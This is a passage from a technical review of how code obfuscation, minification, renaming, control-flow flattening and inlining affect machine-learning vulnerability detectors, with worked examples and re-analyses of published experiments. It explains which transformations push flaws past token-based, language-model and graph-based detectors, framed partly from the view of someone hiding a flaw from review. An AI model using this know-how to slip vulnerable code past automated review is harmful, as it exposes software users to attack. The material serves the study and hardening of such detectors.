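In this hypothetical model, a function with 40 lines and a complexity of 5 gets $z = 1$ and a probability of 0.73, so the model flags it as vulnerable. Putting the same function on a single line lowers $z$ to $-0.95$ and the probability to 0.28, so the model classifies it as safe. If control-flow flattening instead raised the complexity to 15 without changing the line count, the probability would rise to 0.95. Safe functions would also score higher, so flattening could improve this model's recall while producing many false alarms.

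Some JavaScript detectors also use version-history metrics, which minification doesn't alter, but these are usually unavailable to someone who has only the shipped file.

### Spaces and newlines

Removing whitespace may not affect a token-based detector. Chiu (2026), in *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, built a detector for C functions whose lexer (the step that splits text into tokens) extracts names, numbers, operators and punctuation and discards whitespace. The detector also counts pairs of neighbouring tokens, including pairs split by a line break, so a function produces the same counts whether it is written on one line or fifty. Removing comments does change the detector's input, because Chiu leaves them in the token input and acknowledges that a comment mentioning a bug or a fix could reveal the label.

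Pretrained language models such as CodeBERT are more exposed to changes in whitespace. Their tokenisers often store the space before a word as part of the token, so `name` after a space and `name` after a bracket are different entries in the vocabulary. Removing the spaces from `name = getName(req)` to get `name=getName(req)` therefore changes the model's input, even though a person would read the same words. The training data probably included both forms, so the effect may not be large.

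Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, measured how formatting affects detectors. They trained each model with its usual cleaning step, then tested it on the same C and C++ functions cleaned in three different ways. Removing newlines lowered the performance of PDBERT, whose usual cleaning keeps them, by about 6.9%. It should make no difference to CodeBERT, whose usual cleaning already removes them. The models generally did best when the test formatting matched the training formatting. The harshest cleaning step collapsed repeated spaces but left single ones, whereas a minifier also deletes the single spaces around operators, so a properly minified file might lower performance further.

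Das and colleagues found that formatting changes lowered precision and recall by no more than 1% for two token-based detectors, LineVul and SySeVR. But they made those changes with a code editor's automatic indentation, which is closer to tidying code than to minifying it.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, report a far larger effect. They applied 16 transformations, one at a time, to 2,732 C and C++ functions and ran the results through two fine-tuned language models, VulBERTa and PLBART. The predictions changed in 49% of cases, 25% from vulnerable to safe and 24% from safe to vulnerable. Four of the transformations, which alter whitespace, comments or dead code, could be applied to every function and account for nearly two thirds of the transformed code.

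It would be odd for such small edits to have such a large effect. The new predictions look almost independent of the old ones, since they disagree about half the time and the disagreements split evenly, as they would between two unrelated series of coin tosses. A mismatch in how the experiment prepared the transformed code for the models could produce the same pattern, though this is a guess. Hort and colleagues show the breakdown by transformation only in a chart, so they give no number for whitespace alone.

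Minification changes the layout of Python code much less than that of JavaScript code, because Python files have to keep their lines and indentation. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) therefore removed only extra spaces from Python code, but also removed newlines and indentation from Java, C# and C++.

### Names and strings

Renaming does more damage, and the mechanism is easiest to see in a detector that counts words. Chiu's detector weights each word by TF-IDF, a standard formula that favours words which are frequent in one function but rare elsewhere. In its basic form the weight of word $t$ in function $d$ is

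$$w(t,d) = \mathrm{tf}(t,d) \cdot \ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)},$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$ is how often the word occurs in the function, $N$ is the number of training functions, and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is how many of them contain the word. Suppose there are 20,000 training functions. If `return` occurs in 19,000 of them, its factor is 0.05. If `readFileSync` occurs in 200, its factor is 4.6. The classifier then learns from the labels whether each word points towards a flaw or away from one.

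An obfuscated name like `_0x62ab7d` almost certainly never occurred in training. Chiu's vocabulary excludes any word found in fewer than two training functions, so the new name contributes nothing and the evidence from the old name is lost. A minified name like `t` may well be in the vocabulary, but its weight comes from unrelated functions that used the same letter. Ordinary uglifying renames `path` but not `readFileSync`, so a word-count model loses the evidence from `path` and keeps the evidence from `readFileSync`.

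Because LineVul splits names into fragments, even an unknown name gets some representation. A fragment such as `Image` is a clue to what the code does, but the fragments of `_0x62ab7d` are short, meaningless strings. The model can still use the operators, the keywords and the pattern of repeated names, but whether it does depends on how much they improved its predictions during training.

Researchers have studied renaming more than any other change. Hort and colleagues counted 94 different transformations in 28 publications, and 25 of those publications renamed variables. One removed whitespace. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 test a replacement of names, or of names and strings together, without other changes:

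| Experiment | Detector | What the change replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu | word counts | every name, with one shared placeholder | ranking score fell from 0.634 to 0.525 |
| Das and colleagues | LineVul | names, with generic symbols | precision fell by over 67% |
| Das and colleagues | SySeVR | names, with generic symbols | precision fell by 6.7% |
| Li, Qi and colleagues | several fine-tuned language models | variables, parameters and strings, with numbered placeholders | balanced accuracy fell by 1% on average |

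Chiu trained on 21,854 functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, and applied renaming only to the 2,732 test functions. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a detector ranks vulnerable functions above safe ones. A random ranking would score about 0.456, the share of functions that are vulnerable. Before renaming, the token model scored only 0.178 above chance, and renaming removed about three fifths of that margin.

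Renaming may not account for all of the token model's loss. Chiu also tested a model that uses only five metrics (non-blank lines, approximate complexity, token count, brace depth and number of parameters), and its score fell from 0.638 to 0.550, even though renaming shouldn't change any of them. Chiu doesn't explain the drop. The replacement step probably altered more than names, which could have affected the token model too. For instance, if the step's keyword list was incomplete, it would have replaced some keywords with placeholders and lowered the complexity count.

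In a second test, Chiu trained on FFmpeg alone and tested on QEMU. This time, renaming raised the token model's score slightly, from 0.423 to 0.444, and Chiu suggests that it removed misleading project-specific names. But 42.6% of the QEMU functions are vulnerable, so ranking them at random would score about 0.426. The model did no better than chance before the renaming and barely better afterwards, which means renaming could hardly have lowered its accuracy.

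Das and colleagues attribute the gap between the two detectors to preprocessing. SySeVR first replaces the names programmers chose with symbols, so it learns little from them, while LineVul uses the raw names. Both detectors were trained on SARD, a public collection of test programs that mixes production code with synthetic and academic examples. Names in synthetic programs may correlate with the vulnerability label more closely than names in ordinary software do. If so, the 67% drop overstates how much renaming would hurt LineVul on other code.

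The 1% from Li, Qi and colleagues looks reassuring by comparison, partly because their change removes less information. They used Joern to find the variables, parameters and strings in each function, and replaced each one with its own numbered placeholder, such as `VAR0`. A model can still tell when two lines use the same variable, and the names of called functions stay. Chiu replaces every name in the function, including the names of library calls, with the same word. Uglifying is closer to the change Li, Qi and colleagues made.

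Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe functions that a model classifies correctly, can also hide a fall in one when the other rises. Li, Qi and colleagues report that after the replacement the models missed more flaws and raised fewer false alarms. Suppose recall fell from 75% to 70% while the share of safe functions classified correctly rose from 75% to 78%. Balanced accuracy would drop only from 75% to 74%, but the detector would miss 30 flaws in a hundred instead of 25, and the miss rate is what matters to someone trying to get a flaw past review.

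String encoding works on the same principle. A query fragment, file path or HTML tag in a string can be strong evidence of what a function does, and after encoding the detector receives `ZGF0YS8=` instead of `data/`. None of these experiments tests string changes alone. Some string replacements aren't fair tests because they change what the program does. *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Gonçalves, 2025) illustrates one in which a program that printed "Hello, world!" prints "S" afterwards. This may still be a reasonable way to simplify a model's input.

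### Fixed input lengths

Many detectors accept only a limited number of tokens. The limit is 200 in the Python pipeline around VUDENC and 512 in LineVul. If the sink comes after the limit, the detector has to classify the function without it.

In the running example, `readFileSync` is the 44th token of the handler. If a detector reads only the first 200 tokens of a function, the sink falls outside that window once a tool has inserted 157 tokens before it. A few inlined helpers or some dead code could add that many. DeepTective keeps the last 200 tokens instead, so it would lose the source first.

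A language model's input limit applies to the fragments its tokeniser produces, not to whole names. `path` probably takes one fragment and `_0x62ab7d` several, so an obfuscated function can exceed the limit without containing any additional statements. Minification should let more of the program fit, because it shortens names and drops tokens. It could therefore help a detector with a long function whose sink was previously cut off, though this too is an inference and not an experimental result.

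Truncation is already a serious problem in ordinary code. Li, Qi and colleagues examined 5,480 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. In 1,473 pairs (27%), the two versions were identical once cut to 512 tokens. A detector has to give both versions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong whatever it has learned. Obfuscation that makes functions longer would presumably make more pairs identical after truncation.

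Moving the flaw out of the function has a similar effect. *LLMxCPG* reports that, of the transformations tested, extracting code into a new function (the reverse of inlining) generally reduced its detector's performance most, particularly recall. That detector combines a language model with graph queries, so the result applies only loosely to a model that reads a single function.

### Line-level output

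LineVul ranks lines by total attention, which saves a reviewer time in a long function. Removing whitespace leaves only one line, so LineVul ranks the line containing the flaw first. It would score perfectly on a test of whether the flawed line is among the top ten, even though the reviewer still has to read the whole program.

Partly minified code could also distort the ranking. A line's score is the sum of the attention on its tokens, so lines with more tokens tend to score higher. If a compressor joins five harmless statements with commas, the joined line may rank above the short line that contains the flaw.

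Some detectors need lines to make a prediction at all. *Vulnerable JavaScript functions detection using stacking of convolutional neural networks* reports that Mosolygó and colleagues (2021) judged JavaScript functions from vectors representing tokenised lines of code. A minified function would give such a method only one vector to represent everything the function does. In all three cases, running a formatter first would restore usable lines.

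### Six changes at once: two Python detectors

Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga (2025), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors*, examined several of these mechanisms in one experiment. They tested two existing detectors of cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser), VUDENC and an earlier model by Farasat and Posegga. The pipeline turns each token into a vector with Word2Vec, which learns a word's vector from the words around it, and passes at most 200 tokens to the detector.

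From VUDENC's final test set they kept blocks of code that had the label "vulnerable" and contained text typical of cross-site scripting, such as script tags or the names of event handlers. They then applied six kinds of change together. They renamed identifiers, split tell-tale strings, encoded strings as character codes, rewrote some conditions, inserted assignments that do nothing, and added irrelevant calculations. The results for 42 samples were:

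| Detector | Code | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUDENC | original | 97.8% | 80.8% | 86.0% |
| VUDENC | changed | 59.5% | 59.6% | 74.6% |
| Farasat and Posegga | original | 98.8% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| Farasat and Posegga | changed | 40.4% | 40.3% | 57.6% |

Farasat and colleagues emphasise the fall in accuracy, from 97.8% to 59.5% and from 98.8% to 40.4%. But the accuracies before and after almost certainly come from different mixes of code. The changed samples appear to be all vulnerable, as the selection step implies. In that case accuracy and recall are the same quantity, and the table bears this out to within rounding: 25 of 42 is 59.5%, and 17 of 42 is 40.5%. With no safe code in the set there can be no false alarms either, so precision is 100% and F1 depends on recall $R$ alone:

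$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad \frac{2 \times 0.595}{1.595} = 0.746, \qquad \frac{2 \times 0.405}{1.405} = 0.576$$

These are the F1 scores in the table.

The original scores can't come from an all-vulnerable set, because accuracy there is far above recall. The mix can be worked out roughly. VUDENC's recall and F1 imply a precision $P$ of about 92%. If a share $v$ of the test set is vulnerable, the detector's errors are the flaws it misses plus its false alarms:

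$$1 - \text{accuracy} = v(1-R) + vR\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

For VUDENC this gives $0.022 = v(0.192 + 0.071)$, so $v$ is about 8%, and the same calculation for the other model gives about 9%. With so few vulnerable samples in the set, a detector that never reported anything would have an accuracy above 90%, but it would score zero on the 42 changed samples.

Recall is the fairer comparison, since it counts only vulnerable code:

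| Detector | Recall before | Recall after | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUDENC | 80.8% | 59.6% | 21.2 points | 26% |
| Farasat and Posegga | 91.3% | 40.3% | 51.0 points | 56% |

After the comparison is corrected, the drop for VUDENC is a little over half of the 38.3 points calculated from the accuracies. The drop for the other model is still 51 points, so the correction doesn't eliminate the effect.

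Each of the 42 samples accounts for 2.4 percentage points of recall. The 95% confidence interval for recall on changed code is about 44% to 73% for VUDENC and 27% to 56% for the other model. Both intervals lie below the models' original recall. However, the original recall seems to have been measured on the full test set, and these 42 samples may have been easier or harder than average before they were changed. Running both detectors on the same 42 samples before and after the changes would have controlled for this.

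The choice of samples also makes a large effect more likely. Every block contained recognisable cross-site scripting text, and two of the six changes break up or encode such text. Those two changes would have had less to remove from vulnerable code without it.

Farasat and colleagues applied the changes together, so we can't tell from the result which ones mattered. Renaming may have replaced familiar words with ones that have no useful vector, and string encoding may have removed the markers. In long blocks, the added lines may have pushed some of the original code out of the detectors' input, since blocks could already be 200 tokens long before the changes and the input stayed at 200. Testing each change separately would have distinguished these explanations.

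Farasat and colleagues also don't report running the changed programs to confirm that they behave the same and still have the flaw. Such checks matter even for established tools. Hort and colleagues inspected up to 20 outputs from each of 39 supposedly semantics-preserving transformations, taken from four published projects, and found that 23 of the transformations changed what the code did. Farasat and colleagues recommend models based on syntax trees or on control and data flow as a defence, but they didn't test one.

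## Which changes reach the graphs that graph-based detectors use?

Farasat and colleagues recommend syntax trees or control and data flow as a defence, which assumes that obfuscation mostly changes a program's text, not its graph. Kadoshnikov, Izurieta and Revelle (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Program Graph Effectiveness for Binary Vulnerability Detection*, likewise list robustness to obfuscation among the benefits of program graphs. They cite earlier work for this, and their own research questions are about which combination of graphs detects flaws best. Whether the claim holds depends on the transformation and on what the detector takes from the graph.

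### How a graph neural network reads code

A graph neural network starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each node and updates all the vectors in rounds called layers. In each layer, a node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours, a process known as message passing. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepWukong*, a detector for C and C++, give the update in this form, with slightly different symbols:

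$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \sigma\left(h_v^{(\ell-1)}\,W_1^{(\ell)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(\ell-1)}\,W_2^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its starting vector. $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours that send messages to $v$, which in DeepWukong's worked example are the nodes with an edge into $v$. $W_1^{(\ell)}$ and $W_2^{(\ell)}$ are tables of weights learned in training, one for the node itself and one for its neighbours. The activation function $\sigma$ is simple and non-linear, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Devign also learns separate weights for each type of edge, so a message along a control-flow edge can have a different effect from one along a data-flow edge.

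The running example contains a chain of data dependences in which one statement fetches `name`, another builds `path` from it, and a third reads the file. Suppose each vector is a single number, starting at 1 for the statement that fetches the name and 0 for the other two. If all the weights are 1 and $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the numbers develop like this:

| After layer | Fetch `name` | Build `path` | Read file |
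|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Information moves one edge per layer, so it takes two layers to get from the source to the sink. After $L$ layers, a node's vector can depend only on nodes at most $L$ edges away. VulGNN has six layers and, according to Farmer and colleagues, DeepWukong has two. If the shortest route from source to sink has eight edges, the sink's vector in a six-layer network is the same whether the source is user input or a harmless constant.

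The network then has to turn the node vectors into one prediction. VulGNN averages them over all $N$ nodes:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{(L)}$$

The average includes both the source and the sink even if they are far apart, so the model can still learn that functions containing both are often vulnerable. However, it may not detect whether data flows from the source to the sink.

### Shape and node features

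A graph's shape consists of its nodes and the edges between them. Its node features are starting vectors that describe what each node contains. Devign builds each vector from a Word2Vec encoding of the node's source text and a number for the node's type, such as "assignment" or "condition". The graphs of two programs can have the same shape but very different features.

Kadoshnikov and colleagues leave names out of the features. Their detector works on compiled programs and reduces each statement or expression to a generic type, such as "variable declaration" or "call". Edges still connect each variable's declaration to its uses. Renaming a variable therefore doesn't change the detector's input.

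But this approach also discards information about which function a call invokes. If the running example called `cache.get(path)` instead of `fs.readFileSync(path)`, the syntax tree would have the same shape and the same node types. Only the original reads a file chosen by the user, but a detector that doesn't use names can't distinguish the two.

In *Identifying Obfuscated Code through Graph-Based Semantic Analysis of Binary Code*, Cohen, David and colleagues (2025) measured how much graph networks can learn from a graph's shape alone. The task was to decide whether a compiled C function had been obfuscated, with a score of 0.5 equal to chance. They trained five kinds of graph network on control-flow graphs, first with the number 1 as every node's only feature, and then with detailed counts of each node's instructions.

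| Test functions | Balanced accuracy, shape alone | Balanced accuracy, detailed node features |
|---|---|---|
| from the same programs as the training set | 0.59 to 0.63 | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| from different programs | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

Without node features, the networks did only slightly better than chance, even though the graph's shape should be unusually helpful for this task because flattening and virtualisation change it drastically. The result is probably weak partly because some of the obfuscations, such as rewriting arithmetic, barely affect the control-flow graph. Vulnerability detection is a different task, but shape may also be much less informative than node content there.

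### Whitespace removal and renaming

If a tool builds its graph from the syntax tree, removing whitespace changes neither the graph's shape nor its node features. But some tools use line numbers to identify statements. In DeepWukong's worked example, each node's number is the line number of its statement. If an implementation identified nodes this way, a program on a single line could collapse into one node, leaving no graph structure for the detector to use. Running a formatter before building the graph would prevent this.

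Renaming identifiers keeps the graph's structure but may change its node features. Devign's Word2Vec model learned its vectors from the source files of the projects in its dataset, so it has a useful vector for `path` only if that name occurred there, and probably has none for `_0x62ab7d`. In VulGNN, a meaningless name that the tokeniser splits into several pieces could use up most of a node's eight tokens, leaving less room for the rest of the statement. Both detectors can therefore lose accuracy on renamed code for the same reasons as a token-based detector.

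DeepWukong replaces programmer-chosen names before computing the features. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the function `writeDataFromSocketToFile` becomes `FUN0` and its parameters `host` and `port` become `VAR0` and `VAR1`. A version of the same code with shorter names produces identical text after this step. Library function names stay, which preserves information about what each call does. Das and colleagues report that ReVeal also replaces names with symbols.

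The replacement cancels out renaming but can increase the effect of other changes. The example numbers variables in order of first appearance, so adding a new variable at the front of the code being numbered turns the old `VAR0` into `VAR1`, `VAR1` into `VAR2`, and so on. One inserted line could then change the text of every node that mentions a variable, although no existing statement has changed.

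### Function inlining

When a detector builds one graph per function, as Devign does, inlining puts the running example's source and sink in the same graph, close enough for two layers to connect them.

This should matter for many real flaws. *Detecting Interprocedural Software Vulnerabilities Using Causal Deep Learning* (Shuvo, 2026) notes that modern software often has long execution paths across several functions, and that interactions between these functions can introduce vulnerabilities. Inlining would help less with a detector like DeepWukong, which already follows values from one function to another.

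Inlining can also harm detection by making the graph larger. Suppose one number in each node's final vector is 1 at the dangerous call and 0 everywhere else. In a graph of 40 nodes, the average is 0.025. If inlining adds 360 unrelated nodes, the average falls to 0.0025, which leaves a much weaker signal for the rest of the network. Taking the maximum instead would give 1 in both cases. DeepWukong uses both the average and the maximum, so averaging should dilute its signal less than VulGNN's.

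DeepWukong has a different weakness when a graph grows. After each layer, it scores the nodes and keeps only a fixed share. In its worked example the share is 0.7, so seven of nine nodes remain. If added nodes score highly, DeepWukong could drop a node on the route from source to sink, along with its edges. A long inlined helper can also lengthen that route until it has more edges than the network has layers.

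Published experiments seem to have measured only the reverse change, function extraction, which *LLMxCPG* tested. Its detector performed worse after extraction, which fits the idea that detectors do better when the whole flaw is in one place. But that detector isn't a graph neural network, so the result doesn't measure dilution.

### Uglifying and control-flow flattening

Uglifying usually makes small changes to the graph. Removing the variable `path` shortens the route from source to sink by one edge, which could help a shallow network. Joining statements with commas can have a bigger effect, because a single statement node then represents several operations.

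Flattening affects the graph much more. The following code is a safe version of the example, in which `clean` removes any folder names from the user's input. Suppose the obfuscator treats each line as a block of its own:

```js
// before
let name = getName(req);           // A
name = clean(name);                // B
const path = "data/" + name;       // C
res.end(fs.readFileSync(path));    // D

// after
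let state = 1, name, path;
while (state !== 0) {
  switch (state) {
    case 3: path = "data/" + name;          state = 4; break;   // C
    case 1: name = getName(req);            state = 2; break;   // A
    case 4: res.end(fs.readFileSync(path)); state = 0; break;   // D
    case 2: name = clean(name);             state = 3; break;   // B
  }
}
```

The original runs its blocks in one order, A, B, C, D. In the flattened version, every block returns to the dispatcher, which can lead to any block. An analysis that ignores the value of `state` must assume that each of the four blocks can follow any of the other three, for 12 ordered pairs. The table treats the loop test and the `switch` as a single dispatcher node.

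| Property of the graph | Before | After, ignoring the value of `state` |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs of different blocks that can run in succession | 3 | 12 |
| Control-flow edges from A to B | 1 | 2 |
| Control-flow edges from A to D | 3 | 2 |
| Data dependences through `name` and `path` | 3 | 5 |
| Data dependences through `state` | 0 | 5 |
| Blocks that depend on the dispatcher for whether they run | 0 | 4 |

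All the blocks are now two edges apart. In a function with 50 blocks in a row, the first and last would go from 49 edges apart to two. This shortens the paths that messages travel, but the dispatcher adds up the messages from all the blocks, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The four blocks could run in any of 24 orders, and the control-flow graph would have the same shape. Only the numbers assigned to `state` distinguish these orders, so a network has to learn the order from the node features.

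The false data dependences matter more for this function. Cheng and colleagues define a data dependence as a path from a place that sets a variable to a place that uses it, with nothing resetting it in between. Before flattening, C depends only on B, because B replaces the raw name with a clean one. After flattening, there appears to be a path from A through the dispatcher to C that skips B, so the graph contains a data dependence from the user's raw input to the file path. A search for unsanitised input would then report a flaw in safe code. The other false dependence runs from B to itself, as if the program could clean the name twice.

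Without the call to `clean`, the program would be vulnerable, and the flattened graph would still contain the real path from source to sink, because ignoring `state` adds impossible paths but doesn't remove real ones. After flattening, a handwritten query would therefore tend to raise false alarms rather than miss flaws. A learned model could make either error, since its training data probably included very few graphs in which most edges meet at one node.

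### Dead code and encoded names

An opaque predicate adds nodes and makes the real branch appear to depend on the predicate's condition. Like flattening, it removes no true data dependence, because the path the program actually takes is still there.

Das and colleagues added either an empty print statement or a `return` behind a plainly false condition to the start of each function. Recall fell by up to 29% across the graph-based detectors they tested (DeepWukong, ReVeal and DeepDFA). The false condition is a single line, but every later statement that used to run unconditionally now appears to depend on it. A function with 30 such statements would gain 30 control-dependence edges.

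The training data may partly explain the size of this effect. Das and colleagues trained the detectors on SARD, which includes the synthetic Juliet test suite. According to Kadoshnikov and colleagues, Juliet contains many duplicate functions with only minor variations in control flow. A model trained on near-copies can do well by memorising their graphs, and may then fail when one of those graphs has an extra node. Detectors trained on more varied code might be less sensitive to such changes.

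Structural changes can look natural and still alter the graph. *NatGVD* (2025), which presents an attack on graph-based detectors, reports that rewriting a function's structure is more likely to change its dependence graphs than earlier attacks, many of which only replaced names.

Some of these additions disappear if the graph is built from compiled code. Cohen and colleagues found that compiler optimisation sometimes removed an obfuscation completely, leaving many functions processed by one of their two obfuscators identical to the originals. Detectors normally receive JavaScript as source text, so the additions remain unless the detector simplifies the code first.

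Unlike renaming the programmer's own variables, encoding property names removes the sink's name from the node for the call. Devign would lose a clue, but a detector that uses only node types would lose no information because it never had the name.

The decoder can also create misleading connections in a graph that spans several functions. Every encoded name comes from the same array, so data-dependence edges lead from that array, through the decoder, to unrelated parts of the program. Messages from these parts then mix at the decoder, as they do at a dispatcher.

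### Failures before the model runs

A graph-based detector relies on a series of tools to produce its input, and a transformation can break one of them before the neural network runs. In the simplest case, the parser rejects the file. Tools that analyse compiled code need the program to build, and Kadoshnikov and colleagues note that many vulnerability datasets lack the necessary header files or build settings even before obfuscation.

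Measured recall can change depending on how an experimenter counts programs that produce no graph. Suppose a detector flags 70 of 100 vulnerable programs in their original form. After a transformation, 20 of the 100 produce no graph, and the detector flags 56 of the remaining 80. Leaving out the 20 failures gives a recall of 70%, the same as on the original code. Counting them as missed flaws gives 56%, which is closer to what a user would experience.

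Size limits can cause similar failures. Large graphs take more memory, so a pipeline may skip functions above a certain size or truncate their graphs. Full obfuscation is most likely to exceed these limits because it adds so much code.

Many detectors also use slicing, which selects the statements related to one suspicious operation. *VulDeePecker* (2018) starts its slices from calls to library functions such as `strcpy`, which copies text in C. If the program calls the same function under a different name, the tool may not recognise the call, in which case the model has no slice to classify.

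DeepWukong shows how many separate points of failure a pipeline can have. Cheng and colleagues describe these stages:

1. A static analyser works out control and data dependences across functions and joins them in a program dependence graph.
2. The tool looks for starting points, which are calls to any of 1,449 system functions and statements with certain operators, such as `+` or `*`.
3. From each starting point it follows the dependence edges backwards and forwards as far as they go. The statements it reaches form one slice.
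4. It replaces programmer-chosen names with symbols and turns each statement into a vector.
5. The graph neural network classifies the slice as vulnerable or safe.

Researchers can label a whole function by combining the results for its slices. *Learning to Focus* (2025) describes DeepWukong as labelling a function vulnerable if it classifies any of the function's slices as vulnerable. The paper also lists different starting points for slices, including array accesses and pointer dereferences (reads or writes through a stored memory address). Implementations that start slices at different points may therefore fail on different programs.

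The design implies that each transformation would cause trouble at a different stage. Ordinary renaming should do little, because stage 4 replaces the names. Hiding the name of a system function is more serious, because stage 2 may then miss the starting point of a slice. If a function has no other starting points, it has no slices, and under the any-slice rule it would count as safe. An experiment would then record a missed flaw, even though the neural network never received the code.

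Dead code has nearly the opposite effect at stage 2. Every system call or arithmetic operation in it, including the arithmetic in an opaque predicate, can start another slice. More slices mean more chances of a false alarm. Suppose the model wrongly flags 2% of safe slices, and its mistakes are independent. A safe function with five slices then has a $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10%, chance of a false alarm. With 25 slices, the chance is about 40%. Vulnerable functions also get more chances to be flagged, so recall could rise even if the model recognises the real flaw less often.

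Flattening harms detection at stages 1 and 3. The dispatcher controls whether each block runs, so a backward slice from any block includes the dispatcher. The dispatcher depends on `state`, which every block sets, so the slice also includes every block. If only ten of a function's 100 statements relate to a dangerous call, a slice from that call contains about ten statements before flattening but could contain all 100 afterward. Slicing no longer removes irrelevant code, so the network has to find the flaw in the whole function.

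Following fewer kinds of edge would avoid this. *Learning to Focus* reports that VulDeePecker's slices use only data dependences. In the four-block example, a backward slice of this kind from the file read contains A, B, C and D before and after flattening. It leaves out the dispatcher because `state` never feeds into `path`. The false dependence from A to C remains, but it adds no blocks to the slice. However, such a slice also omits genuine checks that a detector may need to recognise safe code, such as an `if` that rejects dangerous file names.

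## Are graph-based detectors more robust in experiments?

The graph-based detector ReVeal was more robust than the token-based LineVul in one experiment and less robust in another. In the first, researchers removed comments and renamed variables. ReVeal kept nearly all of its accuracy, while LineVul's fell to the level of guessing. In the second, either change alone lowered ReVeal's F1 score by about a fifth and hardly affected LineVul's. Both experiments used C and C++ functions, so the programming language can't explain the difference.

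### Reformatting, uglifying and obfuscation on the same detectors

Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Promises*, ran the experiment that favours ReVeal. They trained five detectors on Big-Vul, the dataset on which LineVul had scored an F1 of 0.91, and tested them on altered versions of the test functions. ReVeal and CGIN are graph networks, and CGIN's training is meant to teach it to ignore irrelevant parts of the graph. StackLSTM, an extension of VulDeePecker, reads tokens one after another. LineVul and CodeT5+ are fine-tuned language models. The changes were:

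- **Reformatting:** one of four common code layouts, with everything else left alone.
- **Uglifying:** no comments, a standard layout, and twelve random letters in place of every variable name. A second version differs only in whether it also strips unneeded whitespace.
- **Obfuscation:** new names for variables and functions, no comments, added statements and function definitions, and numbers in a different notation, such as octal. Two further versions reformat the result or strip its whitespace.

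The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%. Ranges cover the different versions of each change.

| Detector | Input | Unchanged | Reformatted | Uglified | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | graph | 63.6% | 63.4–63.6% | 62.3–62.9% | 49.8–50.5% |
| CGIN | graph | 61.6% | 60.4–63.4% | 58.0–58.5% | 55.3–59.4% |
| StackLSTM | tokens | 62.8% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 50.7–53.1% |
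| CodeT5+ | text | 94.6% | 59.0–59.2% | 50.7–54.2% | 37.1–53.6% |
| LineVul | text | 93.1% | 57.7–59.0% | 49.5–50.4% | 40.6–52.1% |
| LineVul, trained on one layout | text | 83.6% | 67.6–68.7% | 55.8–55.9% | 53.6–57.3% |
| LineVul, pre-tokenised | tokens as text | 65.2% | 65.3% | 60.3–61.0% | 60.7–61.4% |

On unchanged code, the two language models score far higher than the other detectors. But reformatting alone, which changes no names, removes 34 or 35 of LineVul's 43 points above chance. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that layout correlates with the labels in Big-Vul. This could happen if some projects contribute more vulnerable functions than others and each project has its own formatting style.

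In one of their examples, LineVul correctly flagged a vulnerable function from the PHP engine but pointed to a harmless line that fills a small matrix with zeros. The tokens with the most attention on that line were `float`, `{{` and `}}`. In the training set these occur together 198 times in vulnerable functions and 67 times in safe ones, although only 7% of Big-Vul's functions are vulnerable. After Imgrund and colleagues changed the layout and rewrote some of the numbers, LineVul classified the function as safe.

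Neither ReVeal nor StackLSTM had this shortcut. ReVeal's graph contains no layout, and StackLSTM presumably discards whitespace, since reformatting changes its score by at most 0.05 points. StackLSTM has no graph, yet it stays within four points of ReVeal in every test, including on obfuscated code, where both fall to chance.

The pre-tokenised LineVul is a more direct test of the same idea. Imgrund and colleagues passed the code through a lexer and gave the model the resulting tokens separated by spaces, which removes newlines and other traces of style. This version starts at 65.2%, close to ReVeal, and stays above 60% throughout. It's still a language model with text as its input, so removing layout provides most of the robustness that seemed to come from the graph. Its starting score may have dropped partly because its pretraining data didn't include code in this form. CodeT5+ trained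 the same way is weaker but similarly steady, with scores between 55.3% and 61.2%.

The LineVul model trained on one layout scores 83.6% on raw code but only about 68% on reformatted code, even though the reformatted code is closer to what it saw in training. Imgrund and colleagues don't explain this result, which makes explanations based on layout alone look incomplete.

Of the two graph-based detectors tested in SAP's *Broken Promises* (2023), ReVeal falls to chance under obfuscation and CGIN stays 5 to 9 points above chance. CGIN's training may explain the difference, but so could the software around the models. The experiment's code relies on two obfuscation scripts by outside developers, and ReVeal ran from a separate repository. CGIN's scores are also noisy, varying by three points across the four layouts even though layout shouldn't affect its graph.

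We can't tell from a balanced accuracy of 50% whether ReVeal missed the obfuscated flaws. It would score 50% if it labelled every function safe, which is what someone hiding a flaw wants, but also if it labelled every function vulnerable, which would catch every flaw and give it 100% recall.

Two scores in the table are well below chance. On obfuscated code that had also been reformatted, CodeT5+ scored 37.1% and LineVul scored 40.6%. Reversing every answer from CodeT5+ would have given 62.9%, so the models must have picked up something that still correlated with the labels, but in the wrong direction. Layout is a plausible candidate, since the models scored near 50% on the same obfuscated code without reformatting.

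### How much weight should obfuscation get?

Imgrund and colleagues rate ReVeal and CGIN as the most robust detectors overall, even though ReVeal failed on obfuscated code. This follows partly from how they combine the tests. For each function they average the detector's predictions over all the altered versions:

$$P(\text{vulnerable}) \approx \sum_{a} P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{version } a)\,P(a)$$

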